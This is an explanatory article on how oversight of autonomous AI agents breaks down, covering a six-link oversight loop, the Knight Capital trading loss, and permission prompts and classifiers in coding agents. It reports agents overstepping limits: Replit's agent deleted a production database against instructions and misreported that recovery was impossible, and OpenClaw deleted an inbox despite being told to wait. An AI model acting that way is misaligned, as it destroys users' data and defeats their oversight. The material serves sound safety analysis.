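# Feedback breakdown between autonomous AI agents and human overseers

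## How a warning about an AI agent is meant to reach someone who can stop it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction between them. A coding agent, for example, can inspect a program's files, edit several of them, run the tests and revise its own work while the person who set the task is in a meeting. Being able to work unattended is a large part of an agent's appeal, but it also means the agent can go wrong when no one is watching. Someone who is able to act then has to find out in time to correct it. A feedback breakdown occurs when the behaviour is corrected too late or not at all.

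Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe a "reduced-supervision paradox". Agents become more useful as people watch them less, but someone still has to check them or build something that does. The less people watch, the more they depend on permissions that limit what an agent may touch, logs of what it did, and points at which a person can interrupt it.

The overseer is the person or team responsible for watching an autonomous system and correcting it. Overseers do not always have authority to act, which means both the recognised power and the practical means to pause, stop or change the system. For example, a night technician may know the password that shuts an agent down but need permission from a manager who is at home without a login. Software can also lack this authority. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, a checking program may inspect an agent's finished work but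 have no power to stop its release.

### The six links

The oversight loop is the path from a system's behaviour to a person with authority to act, and back to the system as a correction. It has six links:

- **Record:** the system, or something attached to it, writes down what it did.
- **Detection:** a person or a program notices that something in the record looks wrong.
- **Delivery:** word of the problem gets to a particular person.
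- **Understanding:** that person works out what is happening and how serious it is.
- **Decision:** someone with authority to act chooses what to do.
- **Correction:** the chosen action takes effect on the system.

Suppose a company has an agent tidy its shared file store overnight, with instructions to delete drafts that nobody has opened for two years. A week earlier, an engineer moved the legal department's contracts to a new folder, which erased each file's last-opened date. At 2:00 the agent reaches that folder, treats a blank date as "never opened", and starts deleting live contracts at about 50 a minute. Deleted files stay in a recycle bin until 6:00, when a scheduled job empties it. After that, nobody can recover the contracts.

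When the loop works, the file store logs every deletion by name, and a monitor checks the log. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags those that look wrong. This one compares the log with the company's editing history and flags the deletion of files that people were working on last week. It then sends an alert, a message meant to make a particular person look at something now, to the phone of the engineer on call. She opens the log and recognises the contracts. Company rules do not let her stop the agent herself, so she calls the head of operations. Passing a concern to someone with more authority in this way is called escalation. He tells her to stop the agent. She revokes its access to the store, watches the log until the deletions stop, and restores the contracts from the bin.

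### Where the loop can break

If any of the six links fails, the contracts are gone by breakfast, but the fixes for each link have little in common.

A break at the record might occur if the log contains only the line "cleanup job running", with no file names, because no monitor can find the contracts in such a log. A similar physical fault contributed to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, which the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson analyses in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed inside it.

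Detection can fail even with a full record. Perhaps nobody reads the log, or the monitor only counts deletions per hour and raises no alert because 50 a minute is a normal rate for a cleanup job.

A monitor can flag a problem correctly and still fail to warn anyone who can act, because the alert goes to an engineer who has since changed jobs. Often the problem lies between two departments. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) recounts a case from an iron and steel plant where a signal was supposed to inform transport workers about the state of the blast furnace. When the signal stopped working, the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. Accidents at the boundary between the two departments were frequent.

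The understanding link fails when the engineer reads "high deletion volume, cleanup agent", reasons that cleanup agents delete things, and goes back to sleep. A long run of false alarms or inattention makes this mistake more likely, but a careful person can make it too. The Moerdijk operators were restarting the plant after maintenance, so they expected alarms and pressure swings and took them for normal. They also had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, so they judged the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

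The next step is deciding whether to intervene. The engineer understands what is going on and calls the head of operations, but gets no answer and does not dare to stop a job that another department ordered. She has no written rules, known as decision rights, on who may pause, stop or restart the system. Whole organisations can also fail to act at this step. Leveson writes that company audits had identified serious risks before the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, but no intervention followed.

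Correction is the easiest link to overlook, because a command can go out and change nothing. Suppose the engineer presses "stop" in the agent's control panel and the panel shows "stopped". The button halts only the program that hands out new work, so several copies of the agent that already hold lists of files keep deleting. Industrial plants had this problem long before AI agents. According to Leveson, in major accidents including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and received confirmation that it had, when it had not. Engineers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved. In a related failure at Moerdijk, staff could not operate three remote-controlled containment valves remotely, and the fire kept them from closing the valves by hand straight away.

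The engineer on the good night keeps watching the log after she revokes the agent's access because the correction link ends with a change in the system's behaviour. She needs fresh evidence of that change, which a message confirming the command does not provide.

### Reliability and delay

A working loop has to meet two conditions. Every link must hold, and the whole circuit must finish before serious harm occurs.

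The arithmetic of the links is simple and rather discouraging. If the links fail independently of one another, the chance that the loop works is the product of the chances that each link holds. Six links that each hold 95% of the time give

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

or about 74%. Roughly one case in four goes uncorrected, although every single link looks respectable. Perfecting one link hardly helps: with a flawless record and the other five links at 95%, the figure rises to 77%. To get the loop as a whole to 95%, the company would need each link to hold a little over 99% of the time. And one bad link sets a ceiling. If alerts reach the right person half the time, the loop cannot work more than half the time, whatever the company spends elsewhere.

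Real links are seldom independent, though. The on-call engineer in the example receives the alert, interprets it and carries out the correction, so if she is ill that night, three links fail at once. A program can also occupy several links. If the agent writes its own activity log, the error that makes it mistake contracts for drafts will also make it log them as drafts, and a monitor that reads only that log will not detect the mistake. Shi and DiFranzo warn about systems that explain and validate their own actions in this way. People can also share a mistaken belief. At Moerdijk, the designers and the operators all believed that the chemical used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst, so no one was looking for a runaway reaction.

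Shared causes raise the 74% figure for a single loop, because the failures fall on the same few nights. If each link fails in 5% of cases, the loop works in 70% of cases when no two links ever fail together and in 95% when all six always fail together. But shared causes make backups less effective. Suppose the company builds a second complete loop. If the two loops have nothing in common, at least one of them works in about 93% of cases. If the second loop has its own log, monitor and alert but relies on the same engineer, head of operations and off switch, the figure is 84%. Safety engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures, and Leveson notes that they can defeat redundancy.

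The 95% figure is also doubtful because companies usually measure each link separately and on quiet days. In a real incident, the fault that makes an agent misbehave may at the same time slow the log and flood the engineer's phone with alerts.

The other condition concerns time. The loop delay is the time from the behaviour to an effective correction, and it is the sum of the delays at the six links. It must be shorter than the time to serious harm. In the example the delays might run as follows:

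| Link | What takes the time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The store writes deletions to the log in batches | 1 |
| Detection | The monitor reads the log every quarter of an hour | 14 |
| Delivery | The engineer sleeps through the first call | 5 |
| Understanding | She opens the log and recognises the contracts | 20 |
| Decision | She tracks down the head of operations, who orders a stop | 30 |
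| Correction | She revokes access and sees the deletions cease | 10 |
| **Loop delay** | | **80** |

Time is counted from the first wrong deletion at 2:00, not from the flag at 2:15. By 3:20 the agent has deleted about 4,000 contracts. They are all still in the bin, and the engineer has 160 minutes to restore them before the 6:00 job runs.

Suppose instead that there were no recycle bin, so each deletion was final, and that the company counted the loss of 500 contracts as serious harm. The agent would delete that many in ten minutes. Even if all six links worked as before and everyone did their job, the loop would still finish more than an hour too late. Faster people would not fix this, because recording and detection alone take 15 minutes.

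A company can shorten the delay before someone stops the agent, or lengthen the time to harm. The largest delay in the table is the half hour spent on the decision, and a rule that lets the on-call engineer stop the agent herself would remove most of it. Leveson describes giving control to a lower level, which gets its information sooner, as the common way to cope with time lags in any control structure. Keeping deleted files for thirty days instead of four hours lengthens the time to harm and requires only more storage. If neither change is enough, the company has to put the control before the action, for instance by holding bulk deletions until a person approves them. Shi and DiFranzo would put such checkpoints before steps that are hard to reverse, and they observe that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late.

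### Origins of the idea

The worry about delay dates back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the belief that a machine must stay under control because people made it and can interfere with it whenever they like. He offered modest evidence, citing checkers programs that learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but a machine that works faster than its overseers may finish its task long before they understand how it did so. As a result, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

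Wiener also saw that the power to stop a machine is of little use without information. He compared the situation to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient cannot stand. In the terms used above, correction is intact but the links that should inform it are missing. This can happen even when the machine is slow. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Wiener recommended, in general terms, that human understanding keep pace with the performance of machines. Where nobody can step in quickly enough, he thought people should be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they want.

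In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and considered how the operator's role varies with the degree of automation. This role is called supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. A computer handles the moment-to-moment control through its own sensors and effectors, while the human receives information from it and adjusts it now and then. An overseer of an AI agent does much the same job. Drawing on a two-day workshop of nine experts, Sheridan and Hennessy reported that industry and government were adopting such systems while researchers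 knew little about how errors arise between the person and the computer. They also cautioned that taking manual work away from operators leaves the system dependent on their decisions and vulnerable to errors in them.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats missing feedback as a cause of accidents in its own right. Older models explained an accident as a chain of events, usually broken parts and human slips. Leveson explains it as a failure of control, and takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby four things that any controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in. Record, detection and delivery provide the fourth. Understanding is the overseer's model, the decision applies the goal, and correction is the way to affect the system. Feedback can fail because the designers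 never provided for it, the channel is faulty, the measuring instrument is poor, or the information arrives late. Leveson applies the same analysis to managers, regulators and legislatures. Her 2026 restatement adds responsibility, authority and accountability to the control loop, and represents authority as the control actions that an organisation assigns to a controller. The model has a wide following in aviation, defence and the car industry, although Leveson concedes that very few scientific studies have compared the methods built on it with a leading older method.

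Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents on AI agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and found more about recording what agents did than about stopping or correcting them. They follow a single agent action through seven stages, from the permission that allowed it to the means by which an affected person can challenge it, and argue that the path "breaks at its weakest missing connection". Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37 documents, points at which someone could intervene in 6, checks independent of the agent in 4, and ways to recover from a wrong action in 2. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a company may well have controls that it does not publish.

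## Knight Capital, 2012: warning e-mails that nobody was assigned to read

On 1 August 2012 a trading system at Knight Capital, a stockbroker in Jersey City, spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. The firm lost more than $460 million. For an hour and a half before the market opened, another of its systems had been e-mailing staff about the underlying fault.

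The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings and penalties. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### How old code came back to life

In 2011 and 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It sent some of its orders to market through an automated router called SMARS. Another Knight system passed SMARS a "parent" order, for example to buy 1,000 shares for a customer. SMARS then sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had bought all 1,000.

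The router therefore had to stop once a parent order was complete. An old SMARS function called Power Peg did this with a counter that added up the shares already traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS program and did not retest Power Peg, which could now run without stopping.

Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part from the first day, 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that selected which function would handle an order. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No written procedure required a second person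 to check the installation, and nobody did. The flag now started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

### Ninety-seven e-mails

Some customers sent orders for trading before the 9:30 opening. At about 8:01, as SMARS processed these orders, an internal Knight system began sending e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by 9:30. The SEC's order describes the recipients as "a group of Knight personnel" and does not identify them or their jobs. Knight had not designed this type of message as a system alert, and staff generally did not read such messages when they came in. Nobody acted on the e-mails before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

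An alert has to get a particular person to look immediately, not just make information available to anyone who happens to look. This requires an arrangement between people as well as software. Someone has to be on duty to receive the alert and know that a response is expected, and there has to be a way to tell that they have seen it, such as a page that they must acknowledge. Knight's e-mails had recipients but, as far as the order shows, no named person who had to respond. If fifteen people receive the same automatic e-mail, each can reasonably suppose that it is meant for someone else. Sending it 97 times does not change that, and may make it look more like routine noise.

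Later accounts tend to overlook that Knight had not set up these e-mails as alerts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as "automated alerts" that nobody dealt with, and lists discipline in sorting alerts among the remedies. That would help a team that neglects the alerts it receives, but Knight first needed to turn the messages into alerts.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

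When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS sent millions of child orders in response to 212 parent orders, which were separate from the early orders that had triggered the e-mails. The child orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, averaging nearly 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS.

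Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The firm first put its loss at $440 million, which The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) noted was more than its revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter.

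This time people noticed quickly. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight managers within minutes. By the third minute, trading volume on the exchange was more than double its recent average. Exchange officials telephoned at about 9:35, but Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to locate the problem in their systems, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

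Knight's tools gave staff little help. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. Knight's main risk monitor displayed positions but not the limits on them, so whoever was watching had to know the limits from memory. It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, and under heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

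In one attempted fix, Knight made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders were still arriving with the reused flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. The web engineer John Allspaw, in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), suggests that it is unsurprising to try going back to the last working version when trouble follows an update.

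Accounts differ on who stopped the trading. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) credits Knight with disabling the program by 10:15, while the Journal's sources said the exchange called several times before deciding to shut the firm off. An unnamed source in Fox Business' *Did Weak Controls Contribute to Knight's Trading Loss?* said that both took steps to stop it. The same source said that Knight had no single person in charge of the problem, which prolonged it, and that the exchange could have cut off all of Knight's orders, but that doing so would have blocked many legitimate ones. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

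The oversight loop had two chances to work that morning, and it broke in different places:

| Link | Before the opening, 8:01 to 9:30 | After the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Held: the e-mails named the router and the old function | Held in part: staff could see the positions, but the monitor lagged |
| Detection | Held in part: software reported an error, but no one recognised a problem | Held: staff and the exchange noticed within minutes |
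| Delivery | Broke: nobody had the job of reading the e-mails | Held: warnings reached Knight's managers |
| Understanding | Not reached | Broke: staff could not find the source |
| Decision | Not reached | Broke: nobody had guidance on when to disconnect |
| Correction | Not reached | Late: one repair spread the fault before the trading stopped |

The two failures were connected because the people looking for the fault after 9:30 needed a clue to its source, and e-mails naming "Power Peg" were already in their colleagues' inboxes, or possibly their own.

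### The missing automatic limits

Once the market opened, a person could hardly have reacted fast enough to prevent serious harm. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, the loss was about $10 million a minute, so Knight would have lost about $50 million even if someone had responded flawlessly in five minutes. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, argue that automated markets generally leave little room for human intervention, because the fastest algorithms react to one another within millionths of a second.

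Automated controls could have intervened sooner, but Knight had not connected them. It had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check could have flagged the problem even if nobody knew about Power Peg, because turning 212 orders into millions is suspicious whatever the cause. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally.

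Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would block further orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If the final positions of $6.65 billion had built up at an even rate, the account would have passed that limit within the first second. SMARS had one control on order prices, but it did not cover these 212 orders, which had come in before the market opened.

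Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since it had one for certain strategies of one trading group. It had also been warned ten months earlier, when a trading desk went on using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not ask more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Could the e-mails have prevented the loss?

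The SEC writes that a procedure for feeding the e-mails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events of 1 August. Allspaw distrusts this kind of reasoning. In his view, a list of things people could have done does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and anyone who knows the outcome will find the warning signs obvious. He asks whether Knight's staff had received such e-mails before, whether they trusted them, and whether the text contained enough to act on. The SEC does not answer these questions in its order. If similar messages had arrived on many mornings when nothing went wrong, ignoring them was a reasonable habit.

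A recipient who opened an e-mail at 8:05 and took it seriously would still have needed to know the function's history to make much sense of the words "Power Peg disabled". "Disabled" sounds reassuring, as if something old had been safely switched off. The recipient would have needed to know that Knight meant to delete Power Peg from every server that week, so no server should have been producing messages about it. The obvious next step would have been to compare the code on the eight servers. Even then, the danger would not have been plain, because the early orders had led to error messages rather than trades. The SEC's order does not explain why later orders led to trades. To foresee that they would, the recipient would also have had to know about the reused flag and the missing counter.

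The recipient would also have needed permission to act. Someone who had found the faulty server could have asked to take it out of service, with little disruption. If the error was still unexplained, the recipient would have had to keep the whole router out of the market on the first morning of the exchange's new programme, and defend that choice if the error turned out to be harmless. Knight had given its staff no rule for either case.

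An engineer who knew SMARS well, was on duty to receive the alert and was free to withdraw a server would have had a good chance of fixing the problem in the 89 minutes available. An accountant who received the same e-mail would probably have achieved nothing. The SEC's "could have" is therefore fair, but it depends on the e-mails reaching someone able to understand them and act in time.

The case for automatic limits is stronger, because they would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. It is also less open to the charge of hindsight, because the SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, 21 months before the accident. The rule requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and against orders that exceed preset capital limits. A commenter on Allspaw's post made the same point against his argument. Limits could have kept the loss small while people looked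 for the fault, though they would not have repaired the eighth server.

### What the regulator required

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and installation, order routers, incident response, and the automatic link between firm-wide capital limits and order entry. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or an agreed alternative, and the consultant then had to check how the changes were working. The SEC did not specify who should receive a warning or who could order a stop.

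By then Knight had merged with a competitor, Getco, to form KCG. KCG's chief executive told clients that it had added automatic shutdowns at preset thresholds, automated alerts and an "Emergency Response Center", according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*. Such controls have since become common. Min and Borch, who draw on 189 interviews with people in the markets, report that trading firms generally have "kill switches" that cancel all outstanding orders at once. But a stop that protects one firm can harm the market if many firms use it together. Min and Borch give the example of the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes. Many trading programs halted automatically because they were receiving doubtful data, and these halts made the disruption worse.

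### A router is not an agent

SMARS followed fixed rules and could not explain what it was doing or ask anyone whether it should make millions of trades in response to 212 orders. The case therefore offers no evidence on whether an AI agent would report its own mistakes, or whether an overseer could rely on its reports. SMARS was also comparatively simple to stop once someone had found the fault, because the router could not look for another way to finish its task. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, and may be impossible to rely on when an agent's actions are irreversible.

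The lesson about limits applies more directly to AI agents. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 systems for trading options with agents built on large language models. Seventeen could execute trades without requiring human action on each order, and 13 could incur unlimited losses. Two brokers' products required the customer to approve every order but still allowed unlimited losses, because approving a trade does not limit how much it can lose.

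## People who approve an agent's actions one by one

Brokers that make customers approve every order are using the permission prompt, the best-known safeguard for AI agents. The software that runs the agent holds back an action until a person allows or refuses it. In this feedback loop, the person decides before the agent acts, so a refusal leaves nothing to correct.

### How permission prompts work

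A language model can only produce text. To delete a file, it writes a request called a tool call, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Because tool calls pass through the harness, it can ask a person for approval before carrying them out.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three ways to avoid these prompts. Users can write "allow rules" that approve certain kinds of command in advance. A narrow rule might cover only a program that formats code, but a rule that lets the agent run any Python program approves nearly everything, because such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Users can also switch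 the prompts off, or confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do but takes work to set up.

In August 2026, auto mode became the default in Claude Code on individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the riskier tool calls in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, which might mislead it into a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

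A user can also type "ask me before you delete anything" into the chat. The harness does not enforce this instruction as it would a permission prompt, so the agent will ask only if the model follows it.

### Two agents that did not ask

Replit sells a service that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a product. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a written directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". During a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program, the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask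 the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports the loss of 1,206 records of executives. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data.

Oversight failed because no proposal to delete the database reached Lemkin. He had the recognised power to refuse one, but the agent could write to the live database without his approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones and had improved its system for restoring earlier versions. The company was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Separating the databases protects live data even if an agent ignores every instruction in the chat.

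The second case involved Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini to sort her e-mail. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. OpenClaw began deleting the inbox anyway.

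This probably happened because the inbox was too big. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long task exceeds the limit, the harness compresses the earlier text to make room. Yue's instruction was part of that earlier text and was apparently lost. She suggested this explanation herself but was not certain of it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and may have missed one.

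The loop first broke at delivery, as it had at Replit, because the agent did not submit its suggestions for approval. This time the overseer noticed while the agent was still working. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the chat in which the agent posts its deletion commands while Yue asks what it is doing and tries to stop it. Record, detection, understanding and decision all worked, but correction failed because her stop messages had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

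Neither Lemkin nor Yue approved the harmful action, so their cases offer little evidence of how well people judge the requests they do receive. Research on automation gives several reasons to expect people to judge those requests poorly.

### Why approval weakens

One reason is volume. Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, and a single reviewer checks one call in ten:

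50 × 20 = 1,000 calls an hour
1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 reviews an hour
3,600 seconds ÷ 100 = 36 seconds a review

The reviewer cannot spend 36 seconds on each request, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to answer as 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of reviews the person can complete in an hour and λ is the number of requests that arrive in an hour, here 100. At 30 seconds a review, μ is 120 and an answer takes three minutes on average. At 35 seconds it takes 21 minutes, and at 36 the queue grows without limit. Agents sit idle while they wait, and the easiest way to get them moving is to approve faster. Reid and colleagues' list of known failures in systems with many agents includes oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

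Thirty-six seconds is also very little reading time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of a system of five agents that had to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Someone reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them all and would get through only 144 words in 36 seconds.

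More time would not solve everything, because people tend to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this bias with two habits. People who see a recommendation before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it, and people making quick, routine decisions do not easily switch to careful analysis mid-task. A permission prompt encourages both habits because it presents a finished proposal, looks much like the previous 50 prompts, and holds up the user's work until someone clicks "approve".

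Attention also fades when a person mostly watches. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who have become so distant from the code they review that they struggle to find and fix simple faults. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 999 times and gets hardly any practice at refusing. Passi and Singh note that, for this reason, a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Yue, who works on AI safety, attributed her own mistake to complacency.

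Overseers' skills also fade, but more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, which leaves them least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents extend this irony to many more people. An agent's overseer is usually also its user, who has handed over the work that would have kept their judgement sharp. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also suggest that the agents could get worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, tired users who approve anything fluent will teach the agent to produce confident plans that are easy to skim.

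The training loop is a hypothesis, and the evidence for the rest is uneven. Much of it concerns chat assistants, essay writing or older kinds of automation, or comes from developers' accounts of their own experience. It supports the view that people rely on AI too readily and lose practice, but it does not measure how quickly people get worse at overseeing agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people might adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way. That makes the task harder, but does not prove that people cannot learn it. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Their reply is that using an explanation takes attention and judgement, and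 that explanations can inspire unwarranted trust. A third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require.

Even an alert expert can approve every step and still get a result that nobody wanted. Huang imagines a record of 47 approvals that shows nothing about where they lead. The imaginary agent that deleted contracts overnight could have asked permission to delete each file, noting that nobody had ever opened it. Each request would have looked reasonable, but the agent would never have mentioned that it was emptying the legal department's folder.

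Huang concludes that people should authorise outcomes instead of operations, but a case from Passi and Singh's fieldwork complicates this. In a computational biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers spotted the mistake only when they reconstructed the agent's steps. An overseer may therefore need to see both the result and how the agent reached it.

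### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic has published figures on how people use these controls. The figures on experience come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, when manual approval was still the default. The others come from the August announcement. A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

| Behaviour | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
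| Users approve a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | Claude Code use; no sample size given |
| Users reject a plan | 39% of plans | Claude Code use; no sample size given |
| Users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users | Claude Code use; no sample size given |
| A session starts with permission prompts bypassed | 25% of sessions | Interactive sessions |
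| A session runs with full automatic approval | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Interactive sessions of users who joined after 19 September 2025 |
| Users interrupt the agent | 5% of turns at around 10 sessions, about 9% among more experienced users | Interactive sessions |

Most of the commands were probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people were careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

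Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Only six of the commands that testers refused got past the classifier, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who had clicked through that many prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

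If the reviewer of the 50 agents picked calls at random and did as well as these testers, she would stop about 1.4% of dangerous commands.

Real users may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Some testers may have assumed that no command in a test environment could do harm. The result also supports the new default in a product that Anthropic sells. Still, the gap is large, and real users would have to be much more careful to close it.

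Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

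### Interrupting instead of approving

The February figures suggest a more hopeful explanation for why people stop approving each step. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have changed how they supervise, and may supervise better, because they can look at several steps together, which is closer to judging the outcome, and save their attention for moments that seem to need it. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

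The argument is reasonable, but a rising interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. It acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it.

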